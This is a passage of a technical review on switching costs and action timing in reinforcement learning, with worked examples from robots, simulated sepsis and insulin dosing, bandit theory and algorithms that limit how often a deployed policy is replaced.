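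*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) tests a related method on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. During training, the method compares the policy's output in each state with its output in a randomly chosen nearby state, and gives the most weight to the largest differences. In a batch with three differences of 0.5 and one of 2.5, the largest influences training 7.4 times as much as each of the others. This emphasis makes sense because a few violent movements can cause much of the damage.

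The robot followed six speed commands in each of ten trials. The smoothed policy followed them about as well as a policy trained the same way without the new term, and it significantly reduced joint speeds, torques and mechanical work. Vertical acceleration also fell, which suggests softer landings. Both policies were trained with ordinary smoothness rewards, so the new term added to the effect of those rewards. In a video demonstration with no pauses between commands and twice the sideways speed, the robot fell when using the policy trained without the new term but stayed upright with the smoothed one. The experiment was too short to measure wear.

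Smoothing has a price when the task rewards speed. In Kobayashi and Yamanaka's simulated running task, stronger smoothing made the robot perform worse.

A penalty on every change discourages steady increases as well as shaking. The commands 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 rise steadily and the commands 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 shake, but both contain four changes of size 1. Taking differences three times gives 0 and 0 for the steady rise but 4 and −4 for the shaking. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) found that penalties on this third difference gave the smoothest control on four simulated tasks, with competitive performance. In heating and cooling systems, the smooth policies switched equipment 60% less often. A similar penalty could let a doctor's program raise a dose steadily while discouraging it from repeatedly raising and lowering the dose. If the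 penalty is part of the reward, the state must include the previous three actions.

### What switching costs do to learning

The methods above limit how a policy changes its actions. But a program that is still learning must try different actions to find out which is best, so penalizing changes also penalizes this exploration.

The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of $K$ actions, called arms, and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. There are no states, so a fixed policy is a single arm and the two kinds of switching cost are the same. In the adversarial version, the losses can follow any pattern fixed in advance. Without switching costs, if the learner sees only the loss of the arm it picked, the best possible regret grows like $\sqrt{KT}$.

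If each switch costs 1, an obvious strategy is to keep the same arm for blocks of $B$ rounds. The learner then switches at most $T/B$ times, but because it makes fewer separate choices to learn from, its regret rises to about $\sqrt{KTB}$. The switching cost and the regret are equal when $B$ is about $(T/K)^{1/3}$, and each is then about $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

For years nobody knew whether this was the best possible. A lower bound from 2014 allowed for a total as small as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the question in November 2026. For a fixed number of arms, the best possible total grows like

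$$\left(\frac{T}{\log T}\right)^{2/3}$$

Simple blocks are slightly inefficient. If losses drift over time, comparing one arm's average in one block with another arm's average in a later block may show a difference that comes from the drift rather than the arms. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a block and gives more weight to the rounds just before and after a switch, when losses have had little time to drift. It also occasionally detours to another arm, and is more likely to do so after a large loss. It switches at most four times per block.

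The new rate is a modest improvement over simple blocks, and switching costs still make learning much harder in the long run. If the number of rounds grows from a million to a billion, $\sqrt{T}$ grows 32-fold, the new rate grows 76-fold, and $T^{2/3}$ grows 100-fold.

The penalty disappears if the learner can determine how every option would have performed. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, study a machine that can use any of $N$ controllers. After each step, their algorithm computes how the machine would have behaved under every controller, so it can learn about them without switching. Its regret, including the effects of switching, grows like $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

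The algorithm assigns a probability to each controller and switches controllers as rarely as those probabilities allow. If the current controller's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.48, the algorithm keeps it with probability $0.48/0.50 = 96\%$. If the algorithm instead drew a new controller at random from those probabilities at every step, it would switch about half the time.

A second rule requires the machine to keep each controller for a minimum time, because switching rapidly between controllers can make it unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a switch can at first double the machine's distance from its resting position, after which the distance shrinks by 10% per step. After seven steps, the distance is at most $2 \times 0.9^7 = 0.96$ times its starting value, so switching every seven steps is safe. If the machine switched every three steps, the factor would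 be 1.46, and five switches could make the distance 6.6 times as large.

Switching also matters less when each arm's average loss stays fixed and individual losses vary by chance. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, recover a 1988 result that regret in this stochastic case eventually grows like $C\log T$, where $C$ doesn't depend on the switching cost. The learner needs to try the worse arms relatively few times and can group those tries into increasingly long blocks.

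Losses from switching can take a long time to become small relative to losses from trying the worse treatment. If two treatments succeed 60% and 50% of the time, a learner in theory needs to try the worse one about 450 times in 10,000 rounds, which loses about 45 successes. If it groups those tries into ten blocks, it switches about 20 times. If each switch counts as one lost success, switching increases the total loss by nearly half.

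### Which case fits a clinic or a robot

A doctor sees only the effect of the chosen dose, so a clinic can't rely on the full-information result. The stochastic case is a reasonable fit across many similar patients, at least until the mix of patients or the standard of care changes. Giving the next patient a different dose also doesn't expose any patient to a sudden change in dose.

Within one patient, the illness changes as the infection worsens or clears, so the program can mistake recovery for the effect of a new dose. This is closer to the adversarial case, although the changes aren't designed to mislead the program and 18 decisions are too few for long-run growth rates to mean much. Comparing readings just before and after a dose change could help with norepinephrine, which acts within minutes, but would help much less with a blood pressure pill that takes weeks to work. A program should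 therefore learn about doses mainly by comparing patients, and change a patient's dose only when the treatment requires it.

A robot can come much closer to full information. If engineers have an accurate model of a drone and can infer a gust of wind from its motion, they can calculate how every other controller would have handled the same gust. For a gripper pushing a cable around a post, the model of contact may be too inaccurate for that, in which case the robot has to try each option. If every bench trial starts from the same position, the results should have fairly stable averages, so the stochastic case applies and the engineers can test each option in long blocks.

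## Deciding when to act

Caps and penalties discourage needless changes, but the policy still has to choose a dose or command at every step. A designer can instead let the policy decide whether to act, or have it choose both an action and how long to hold it.

### A fixed price for each action

In impulse control, a system runs on its own and a controller intervenes only at moments it chooses, paying at least a minimum price each time. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, combined this idea with reinforcement learning in a method called LICRA. It trains two policies, which work together at each step:

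1. An action policy proposes an action.
2. A switching policy decides whether to carry it out.
3. If the answer is yes, the program acts and pays the cost. If not, it does nothing, which is free.

The action policy learns from the steps on which the program acted, and the switching policy learns from all of them. A typical cost is

$$c(s,a) = \kappa + f(a), \qquad \kappa > 0$$

where $f(a)$ grows with the size of the action. The fixed part $\kappa$ discourages constant small corrections. If $f(a)$ is the size of a dose change, ten changes of 0.01 cost as much as one change of 0.1. With $\kappa = 0.5$ added, they cost 5.1 and 0.6.

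For an infusion, "doing nothing" has to mean leaving the pump at its current rate, so the action should be a change in dose. If the action were the dose itself, holding a steady dose of 0.2 for 18 steps would count as 18 actions, and only stopping the drug would count as doing nothing.

LICRA can also enforce a budget on the number of actions. The state then includes the number of actions left, and training applies a large penalty if it falls below zero. Because the policy receives this number as input, it can learn to save an action for later. For patients, though, a hard budget could block a change in an emergency, so a penalty for each change seems safer.

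Mguni and colleagues tested LICRA on simulated highway driving, with a fixed penalty for every use of the accelerator or brake. LICRA averaged 2.63 using PPO for both policies, compared with 0.24 for PPO alone. On a simulated lunar lander, LICRA's best version scored 98.0 and the best standard method scored 61.2. Part of the advantage probably arises because an ordinary policy that can output any acceleration between −1 and 1 will rarely output exactly 0, so it incurs the penalty at almost every step.

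### When waiting is best

The switching policy compares two values:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{ \underbrace{\max_a \big[r(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(s')\big]}_{\text{act}},\; \underbrace{r(s,0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(s')}_{\text{wait}} \Big\}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and 0 stands for doing nothing. Mguni and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the best policy, but their proofs don't cover the neural networks in their experiments.

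Suppose a patient's current norepinephrine dose keeps blood pressure on target in a share $p$ of steps, and a better dose would do so in 90%. Each change costs as much as losing one step on target. With $n$ steps left, changing the dose now gains $n(0.9-p)$ steps, so it is worthwhile only if

$$p < 0.9 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With ten steps left, the program should change the dose if $p$ is below 80%. With four steps left, the threshold is 65%. A patient at 70% should therefore get the new dose with ten steps left, when it gains two steps, but not with four left, when it gains only 0.8, less than the switching cost. If the switching cost were two steps, the threshold with ten steps left would fall from 80% to 70%. *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (Mguni, 2024) proves a similar result for two competing players, who act in fewer states as the cost rises.

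The threshold can also determine how long to wait. Suppose a robot drifts 1 cm further off its path every second and loses one point per second for each centimetre. A correction costs 8 points. If the robot corrects its position every $n$ seconds, its average loss per second is

$$\frac{8 + n(n-1)/2}{n}$$

The average penalty per second is 3.67 if the robot corrects its position every three seconds, 3.50 if every four and 3.60 if every five, so it should wait until it is 4 cm off before correcting. If the drift is perfectly predictable, it can set a timer for four seconds without checking its position in between.

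### Choosing an action and how long to hold it

TACOS, a method from *When to Sense and Control?* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), works like this timer. It trains a policy to output an action $a$ and a duration $\tau$. The program holds the action for that time, then measures the state and decides again.

Holds of different lengths don't fit an ordinary decision process with equal steps. TACOS therefore treats each hold as a single step, with the reward

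$$R = \int_0^{\tau} r(s_u, a)\,du \;-\; c$$

The next state is the situation at the end of the hold. Because the task has a fixed length, the state also includes the time left, which falls by $\tau$. Standard algorithms such as SAC and PPO can then train the policy without modification. A designer can also replace the cost $c$ with a limit on the number of decisions, using a counter in the state to track them.

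For example, suppose a program holds a dose for five steps, four of which end on target, and each decision carries a penalty of 0.5. The hold earns $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$, while five separate decisions to give the same dose would earn only 1.5. The penalty applies to each review, even if the dose stays the same. That suits staff time but not gear wear. A penalty for gear wear should depend on the previous action, as TACOS allows.

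With a penalty of 0.1 per decision, a TACOS policy swung a simulated pendulum upright and balanced it with 24 decisions instead of 200. It held full torque for long periods on the way up and made frequent corrections at the top. However, reversing full torque is the largest possible change in command, and a fixed penalty per decision does not prevent it. A policy that treats a patient or drives a gearbox would still need a cap on the size of each change.

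In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) used the method on a small remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot. The policies earned about as much task reward as policies that acted at every step, while sending roughly half as many commands or fewer. When someone pushed the four-legged robot, its policy went from 16.7 commands a second to 50, then slowed again once the robot was stable. A separate motor controller kept running at its normal rate, so the legs had fast feedback between the policy's decisions. An infusion has no such controller unless the hospital adds one.

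Learning to choose durations can take many training episodes. TACOS with SAC needed about 6,000 for the pendulum. Treven and colleagues reduced the number by learning a model of the system. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) develops this approach further.

### Adaptive timing for simulated sepsis patients

Wang and colleagues used TACOS in MedGym, their benchmark for treatment policies. They fitted a separate simulator to the records of each of 770 sepsis patients from the MIMIC-III database. The simulators track oxygen saturation, oxygen pressure in the blood, bilirubin (a marker of liver function), consciousness, urine output and lactate. A policy sets the inspired oxygen, vasopressor rate and intravenous fluid. Simple equations describe how all these affect one another, and a neural network corrects the equations to match the patient's record. The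 simulator can predict the patient's state after any length of time.

The reward is based on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure in which lower is better, with an extra penalty for vasopressors. The simulators don't track blood pressure, and in their basic equations vasopressors only do harm, raising lactate and reducing urine output. The dose itself also raises the SOFA score. Unless the neural network adds some benefit, a policy can therefore improve its results by withholding a drug that real patients may need to survive.

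The team divided the patients into seven groups of 110 and held out ten from each, which gave 70 test patients. They trained three types of policy:

- A population policy learned from a model of all 100 training patients in a group.
- A cluster policy learned from a model of ten training patients whose simulators behaved similarly.
- An individual policy learned on the test patient's own simulator.

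The individual policy is a best case, because it requires a patient's full record, which a hospital can't have before treatment starts. Assigning a test patient to a cluster also required that patient's record.

Each policy could make up to 20 decisions over 96 hours. With fixed timing, decisions were 4.8 hours apart. With adaptive timing, the policy chose intervals of 0.5 to 36 hours. The table shows results for a trust-region method with a Lagrange multiplier, with standard deviations across patients.

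| Policy | Timing | Average SOFA | Final SOFA | Time with lactate below 4 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Fixed | 6.41 ± 1.72 | 5.63 ± 1.76 | 97.5% ± 12.7 |
| Individual | Adaptive | 6.20 ± 1.87 | 5.87 ± 1.86 | 96.0% ± 13.8 |
| Cluster | Fixed | 7.23 ± 1.59 | 6.61 ± 1.54 | 91.5% ± 23.6 |
| Cluster | Adaptive | 7.16 ± 1.68 | 6.55 ± 1.67 | 88.4% ± 25.6 |
| Population | Fixed | 7.96 ± 1.90 | 7.34 ± 1.87 | 89.2% ± 29.5 |
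| Population | Adaptive | 7.45 ± 1.99 | 7.28 ± 2.03 | 89.4% ± 24.1 |

Adaptive timing lowered the average SOFA score for all three types of policy, but under the cluster and individual policies, patients spent more time above the lactate limit. The average time rose from 8.2 to 11.2 hours under the cluster policies and from 2.4 to 3.8 hours under the individual policies. Patients' final SOFA score was also slightly worse under the individual policies.

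Four other algorithms gave similar results. Across all five algorithms and three types of policy, adaptive timing lowered the average SOFA score in all 15 comparisons but reduced the time with safe lactate in 10 of them. In a second test with a different grouping and 15 held-out patients, it lowered the average score in only 9 of 15 comparisons and reduced the time with safe lactate in 11.

The differences in SOFA score are also small compared with the spread between patients. Much of that spread probably reflects how ill the patients were, so comparing each patient's results under both schedules might still reveal a small effect. But the team trained each policy with only one random seed, so some differences could come from chance variation in training. This variation partly averages out over 70 individual policies, but less so over the population policies, which showed the largest improvement.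 There seem to be only seven of these for each schedule, one per group.

Personalisation had a larger effect than timing. With fixed timing, the average SOFA score was 1.55 points lower under the individual policies than under the population policies, and 91% of patients had a lower final score. The cluster policies achieved about half of that improvement.

A second version of MedGym uses synthetic records to simulate patients with low blood pressure. Across ten test patients, adaptive timing increased the share of time that blood pressure was at least 65 mmHg from 78% to 96% under individual policies, but reduced it from 77% to 62% under cluster policies.

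The team tested offline learning only with fixed timing, on ten held-out sepsis patients. They generated records by running an individual policy on each simulator, then trained three methods on those records. The table gives the final SOFA scores.

| Method | Individual | Cluster | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| CQL | 6.55 | 7.57 | 6.98 |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

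Guarded CQL, which avoids unfamiliar states and doses, did best at the individual level. But the policies that generated the records scored 5.16, better than any policy trained on those records. More closely matched records didn't always help, since CQL did worse when trained on records from a patient's cluster than on records from the whole population.

These tests don't show whether a program can learn good timing from hospital charts. Doctors tend to check sicker patients more often, so a program might wrongly learn that frequent checks cause bad outcomes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can match a patient's record and still incorrectly predict the effects of treatments the patient never received.

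### Interventions with lasting effects

A program can end a hold early, but it can't take back an injection of long-acting insulin. Mguni, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, add the remaining effect of earlier actions to the state. In its simplest form, this effect is

$$z_{t+1} = \rho\, z_t + \eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the new dose and $\rho$ is the share of the effect that remains after each step. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a dose of 10 units has an effect of 5.3 units six steps later, and a second dose of 10 then raises the total to 15.3. A policy that sees only the current glucose level could keep adding insulin before the earlier doses have finished working, and cause a dangerous low.

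At each step, MINT chooses between doing nothing, a brief intervention and a lasting one. Separate policies set the sizes of the interventions. The state includes the remaining budget, and MINT blocks any action that would exceed it.

The team tested MINT on a simulated adolescent with type 1 diabetes over 24 hours. Fast-acting insulin was the brief intervention and background insulin the lasting one. MINT kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 90.9% of the time, averaged over five training runs. A SAC policy that had the same information but set both doses together reached 64.7%. The best of the other methods, which held each choice for a fixed time, reached 69.5%. Glucose never fell below 70 with any method, but all of them used a safety filter against low glucose, so this result is weak evidence about MINT itself.

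The experiment covers one virtual patient with one meal schedule, which is far too little to support clinical use. It also doesn't show that tracking the remaining effect caused the improvement, because the SAC policy had that information too. On a simulated running robot, MINT had a higher average return than SAC even when $\rho$ was 0 and no effect lasted. Much of MINT's advantage may therefore come from the option of doing nothing.

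### Harm between observations

LICRA checks the state at every step, even when it takes no action. TACOS reduces the number of measurements as well as actions, so it can't detect or respond to problems during a hold.

In MedGym, a hold can last 36 hours, and the safety cost used in training counts violations only at decision times. If a patient's lactate is 3.5 at one decision, rises to 6 and falls back to 3.5 by the next, the safety cost is zero. The training limit was an average safety cost of 0.1, so the policy could break one safety criterion at two of its 20 decisions. If each of those decisions began a 36-hour hold during which lactate stayed high, the patient would spend 72 of the 96 hours above the lactate limit, and the policy would still meet its training limit.

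The SOFA-based reward does accumulate throughout each hold, but lactate isn't part of the score. This might explain why adaptive timing improved SOFA more reliably than lactate, although Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They did measure lactate throughout the whole period when evaluating the finished policies, which is how the extra hours became visible. In a simulator, a designer can also train with the safety cost added up over the whole hold:

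$$C_k = \int_0^{\tau_k} c(s_u, a_k)\,du$$

Long holds also magnify a simulator's errors. When Sukhija and colleagues let the policy for the small car hold a command for up to ten steps, or a third of a second, it performed well in simulation but clearly worse on the real car. Policies limited to three, four or five steps transferred better. A full-sized car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 5 metres during a ten-step hold.

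The longest safe hold depends on how quickly harm can develop. If a patient's blood pressure could fall by 1 mmHg per minute, it could drop from 72 to 55 mmHg in 17 minutes, so a four-hour hold would be unsafe without monitoring.

The expense or risk of observing can also differ from that of acting. *Active Observing in Continuous-time Control* (Holt, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) gives the example of chemotherapy, where a program can adjust the dose continuously but CT scans are expensive. For norepinephrine, a bedside monitor can read blood pressure continuously at little extra cost, but sudden dose changes are risky. The program should therefore track the pressure throughout a hold and end the hold early if the pressure approaches a limit. Measuring lactate requires a blood sample, so the designer should set a maximum time between samples. Training should include the early endings so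 that the policy learns how long its holds actually last.

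## Deciding how often to replace the deployed policy

A hospital or a robot fleet can keep a policy until it has learned enough to justify the switching cost of a new one, just as a program can hold a dose for several steps. Waiting too long leaves patients or robots with a policy that the data already show is worse.

*A Tutorial* (2025) places low-adaptive learning between online and offline learning. A low-adaptive program collects data under a limited number of policies and trains on each dataset many times.

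We can compare the methods on a task with 10 steps, 100 states and five actions, run for a million trajectories. This gives $HSA = 5{,}000$ combinations of step, state and action, and $T = KH$ = 10 million steps in total. Most of the bounds below ignore constant factors, and the regret bounds also ignore logarithms, so the numbers are only rough guides.

### Waiting until the data have grown

Bai and colleagues' algorithm keeps two tables of $Q$ estimates. It updates one as data arrive and chooses actions from the other. It copies the estimate for a step, state and action into the second table only when the number of visits to that combination reaches a preset value, so the deployed policy stays the same between copies.

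The simplest preset values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. One more observation hardly changes an average of 1,000 observations, whereas another 1,000 reduce the average's typical error by about 30%. Under this doubling rule, a million visits trigger 20 copies. If the example's visits are spread evenly, each combination gets 2,000 visits and 11 copies. The total is then at most 55,000 replacements, and fewer if some copies leave the preferred action unchanged.

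The rule that Bai and colleagues analyse is much more cautious. It copies at every visit until a combination has about $10H^2$ visits, which is 1,000 here. After that, it copies each time the visits grow by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{1}{2H(H+1)}$$

or about 0.45%. After 10,000 visits, for example, the next copy comes about 45 visits later. Longer delays are risky because the estimate for one step depends on the estimates for later steps, so errors from outdated values can compound.

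With 2,000 visits per combination, this rule allows about 5.8 million copies. The example has only a million trajectories, so the policy could change after every one.

The published bound, $H^3SA\log(K/A)$, is about 6.1 million. It limits the local switching cost, which counts every altered entry in the policy. Altering all 1,000 entries after each trajectory would make about a billion changes, most of which the bound rules out. The bound doesn't usefully limit the number of replacements, which can't exceed 999,999 anyway. With a billion trajectories, the bound rises only to 9.6 million, so at least 99% of trajectories would begin without a replacement.

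The delay does not worsen the regret bound, which is $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, the same as for a version that updates continuously.

Infrequent changes also let many robots practise at once, since they can all run the same policy until the next replacement. Bai and colleagues show that $M$ machines can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in about

$$H^3SA + \frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2 M}$$

rounds, where each machine completes one trajectory per round. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, one machine needs 50.5 million rounds and 100 machines need 1 million. Even an unlimited number of machines would need 500,000, because the first term doesn't shrink.

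### Eliminating bad policies in stages

Qiao and colleagues fix the times for replacing the policy before learning starts. Their algorithm, APEVE, begins with every deterministic policy as a candidate. Each stage has three parts:

1. Crude exploration: For each combination of step, state and action, the program finds the candidate most likely to reach it and runs that candidate for a fixed number of trajectories. It works through the steps in order, because it needs estimates of the early steps to find its way to later ones. If a transition turns out to be very rare, the program redirects it to a dummy state.
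2. Fine exploration: The program visits all the combinations again, using its better estimates, and learns the transition probabilities more accurately.
3. Elimination: It uses these probabilities to estimate the value of every candidate and drops those that are clearly worse than the best.

Suppose the estimates are accurate to within 0.5 steps of reward, and the program drops every candidate policy whose estimate is at least 1 step below the highest. The best policy survives, and the actual reward of any other surviving policy is at most 2 steps lower.

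If there are $K$ trajectories in total, stage $k$ lasts for $2K^{1-1/2^k}$ of them, except for the last stage, which ends when they run out. With a million trajectories, the first three stages last about 2,000, 63,000 and 356,000, and the fourth uses the remaining 579,000. A thousand times as many trajectories would add only one stage.

The stages grow this fast because the program can afford to run the surviving candidates for longer once it has dropped the worst ones. After a stage of length $n$, the error in the estimates is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out other factors, the regret of the next stage is therefore

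$$K^{1-1/2^k} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{K^{1-1/2^{k-1}}}} = \sqrt{K}$$

Every later stage adds about the same regret, and the number of stages grows only as $\log\log K$.

A few stages can still involve many replacements. Each stage runs up to 5,000 policies in crude exploration and another 5,000 in fine exploration, so four stages allow up to 40,000 replacements. If a committee took a week to approve each policy, approving all 40,000 would take about 770 years.

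APEVE is impractical for other reasons too. In the example, the first stage has only 1,000 trajectories for the 5,000 policies of crude exploration, so most of those policies would never run. The regret proof requires about $S^8A^6H^{10}$ trajectories, which is $1.6 \times 10^{30}$ in this case. APEVE would also have to evaluate $5^{1000}$ candidates, a number with 699 digits. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

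Crude exploration would also be dangerous for patients, because it seeks out every state, including the harmful ones. For the norepinephrine infusion, it would look for policies that lower blood pressure below 55 mmHg in as many patients as possible.

### Counting batches instead of replacements

A batch is a block of trajectories whose data the program examines only when the block ends. One batch can contain hundreds of policies. In crude exploration, APEVE can choose all 500 policies for a given step at once, so it needs one batch per step, or 10 per stage. Fine exploration adds one more batch per stage, so four stages take 44 batches. The variant APEVE+ skips crude exploration after the second stage, which reduces the total to 24.

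Which count matters depends on what takes money or time. If experts must approve each policy separately, the hospital needs up to 40,000 approvals. If they can approve the whole procedure in advance, as in the Oralytics trial, the main burden may be analysing the data 24 times.

The number of replacements also depends on what counts as a policy. A hospital could assign each patient at random to one of the 500 policies in a batch and call them a single randomised policy. It would then count only one replacement per batch, but patients would receive the same treatments as before. A committee should therefore ask how many different treatment rules a "single" policy contains.

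The next table compares APEVE with three other approaches. UCB-Advantage is a 2020 refinement of delayed Q-learning. Gao and colleagues describe each combination of state and action by $d$ features, and replace the policy when a measure of the information collected about those features doubles. In the table, $d = SA$, so no two combinations share information. LARFE, also by Qiao and colleagues, explores first and then keeps the best policy it has found.

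| Method | What the bound counts | Switching bound | In the example | Regret bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Altered entries | $H^3SA\log(K/A)$ | 6.1 million | 7.1 million |
| UCB-Advantage | Altered entries | $H^2SA\log T$ | 810,000 | 710,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | Replacements | $dH\log T$ | 81,000 | 1.1 billion |
| APEVE | Replacements | $HSA\log\log T$ | 14,000 | 71 million |
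| LARFE, then its best policy | Replacements | $HSA$ | 5,000 | 37 million |

If the reward at each step is at most 1, no program's regret can exceed 10 million in this example. The last three regret bounds are higher than that, so they give no information about performance here.

### Why thousands of replacements can be necessary

Qiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They construct a task in which each deterministic policy follows a single path, and an unknown reward can lie at the end of any of about $HSA$ paths. An algorithm can find the reward only by trying the paths, and each new path requires a new policy.

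In the example, this task has at least 1,980 paths. With 989 replacements, an algorithm can try at most 990 of them. If the reward is equally likely to be on any path, the algorithm misses it at least half the time. Any algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero therefore needs a number of replacements proportional to $HSA$. If its regret must also grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, it needs about $HSA\log\log T$ replacements, which matches the number APEVE uses.

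Bai and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of $HSA$ on the number of altered entries, but not on the number of replacements. In the example, a single replacement can alter up to 1,000 entries, so five replacements might be enough to alter 5,000. The newer result rules out this possibility.

An algorithm with $\sqrt{T}$ regret also needs at least about $\log\log T$ batches, again ignoring constants. The best lower bound that Qiao and colleagues cite is $H/\log T + \log\log T$, which is 3.4 in the example, compared with 24 batches for APEVE+. It is unclear how much of that gap a better algorithm could close.

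These results assume that data from one state gives no information about another. Real tasks are usually easier, since a patient at 58 mmHg probably responds much like one at 59. If 10 features captured everything relevant in the example, the bound of Gao and colleagues would fall from 81,000 replacements to about 1,600. But if the features left out something important, the bound would no longer apply.

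Replacements can also become rarer when some actions are clearly worse than others. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an earlier bound that includes its constants:

$$N_{\text{switch}} \le \sum_{s,a,h} 4H \log\!\left(\frac{N_h(s,a)}{2H}+1\right)$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of visits to a combination. If all 5,000 combinations receive 2,000 visits each, the bound is 923,000. But a good learner gradually stops trying inferior actions, so their visits no longer trigger many updates. If each state and step has one best action, and these 1,000 combinations receive nearly all the visits, their share of the bound is about 249,000. The saving depends on how quickly the program can tell the actions apart, and two nearly equal doses may take a very long time.

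*Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that some methods need a lot of data before their regret guarantees apply. Its Q-learning method needs less data and still keeps the number of policy replacements logarithmic. It also covers federated learning, where several machines learn together, and limits how often they must communicate. These bounds differ from Gan's result for bandits, in which every change of arm adds to the loss.

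### What happened when researchers tested the rules

Xu and colleagues ran the first broad test of replacement rules in 2021. They used the simulated sepsis task, 56 Atari video games and six simulated robots. An off-policy algorithm trained a policy in the background, and one of five rules decided when to deploy it:

- Fixed schedule: Replace the policy every 1,000 steps.
- Visits: Replace it when the visits to any combination of state and action reach a power of two. Similar states share a count, because exact states rarely recur.
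- Information: Replace it when a measure of how well the data cover the features doubles.
- Actions: Replace it when the deployed and training policies disagree too often on a sample of recent states.
- Features: Replace it when the two networks represent recent states too differently.

The visits and information rules come from theory. For the features rule, the program takes the output of a hidden layer in each network and calculates the similarity

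$$\text{sim}(x) = \frac{f_{\text{dep}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{train}}(x)}{\lVert f_{\text{dep}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{train}}(x)\rVert}$$

averaged over 512 recent states. A value of 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction. The program replaces the policy when the average falls below a threshold.

The team scored each rule by the natural logarithm of the reduction in replacements, compared with deploying every update. A rule scored zero on a task if its reward fell by more than 20%. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests in *Beyond Information Gain* with ten training runs on the sepsis task and five on the others, up from three. The table gives the 2021 score followed by the 2023 score.

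| Rule | Sepsis | Atari games | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 9.63 / 9.30 | 3.61 / 3.60 | 8.20 / 8.26 |
| Fixed schedule | 6.91 / 6.91 | 3.15 / 3.25 | 6.91 / 6.68 |
| Information | 8.88 / 8.39 | 2.11 / 2.33 | 4.83 / 4.69 |
| Actions | 4.16 / 3.93 | 2.82 / 3.22 | 3.45 / 5.26 |
| Visits | 0 / 0 | 1.81 / 1.83 | 1.92 / 1.90 |

On the sepsis task, the features rule reduced replacements about 15,000-fold in 2021 and 11,000-fold in 2023. The fixed schedule's score of 6.91 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. The schedule still beat the two rules from theory in five of six comparisons, losing only to the information rule on the sepsis task.

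The visits rule probably failed there because the state contains 184 numbers. Even after grouping, the program will keep reaching new states, and each first visit triggers a replacement because 1 is a power of two. With only 20 states, first visits would soon stop.

The actions rule had a different problem. In Pong, the share of actions that changed after a single training update fluctuated widely, while the features changed much more steadily. A tiny update can reverse the ranking of two actions with almost equal estimated values in many states without changing much that matters. A hospital would still care about such reversals if the two actions were very different doses.

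We can learn little about treatment from the sepsis results, because a random policy already earned an average of 13 out of 15, which corresponds to a survival rate of 93%. Even if ordinary training reached a perfect 15, a policy would need only 12 to pass the reward test. A random policy that was never replaced would therefore get a better score than any rule in the table.

The features rule also had an advantage over the fixed schedule because the team chose the rule's threshold through trial runs. Trial runs are easy in a simulator, but each one on real patients would need its own series of deployments. The fixed schedule needed little tuning and gave steadier training on the robots. It also lets hospital staff know when the next review is due.

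Even a thousandfold reduction can leave too many replacements. In an Atari run of 3 million steps, the fixed schedule replaces the policy 3,000 times. These rules are much better suited to a robot that loads new software automatically than to a device that needs approval for each replacement.

### Learning with about ten deployments

Some researchers study how much a program can learn from a small number of deployments. Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Matsushima and colleagues that uses ten deployments. In each round, a fixed policy collects data, and the program trains several models of the environment on those data and uses them to prepare the next policy. If each round lasted three months, as in the change control plan described earlier, ten rounds would take two and a half years.

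The method outperformed several offline methods, but its final rewards were well below those of SAC with continuous updates, even though it used about ten times as much data. So in these tests, limiting the number of deployments meant using more data and getting worse performance.

More deployments can recover much of that performance. In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared the features rule with offline methods on simulated robots. The features rule matched online training with orders of magnitude fewer policy replacements than usual. No offline method matched online training when its data came from random or mixed-quality policies. They suggest that medical programs could begin with offline data and improve through occasional deployments. This would avoid a random starting policy, although the later policies would still need safety checks.

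### Deciding whether one replacement is worth it

A hospital with a policy in use and a candidate in hand has a simpler decision. Ma, Yang and Szabó (2024), in *To Switch or Not to Switch?*, study this choice using only existing records. They define the net value of a new policy as

$$V_N^{\text{new}}(s_0) = V^{\text{new}}(s_0) - C(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $C$ is the cost of the change. The hospital should switch only if this exceeds the old policy's value.

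Suppose the current infusion policy keeps patients on target for 9.5 steps. Candidate A achieves 12 steps but has a switching cost equivalent to 4 steps, so its net value is 8. Candidate B achieves 11 steps with a switching cost of 1, so its net value is 10. The hospital should choose B, even though A treats patients better once it is running.

This calculation sets the whole cost against a single trajectory. A hospital will usually treat many patients before the next replacement, so the cost should be spread over all of them. With $n$ patients, the change pays for itself if

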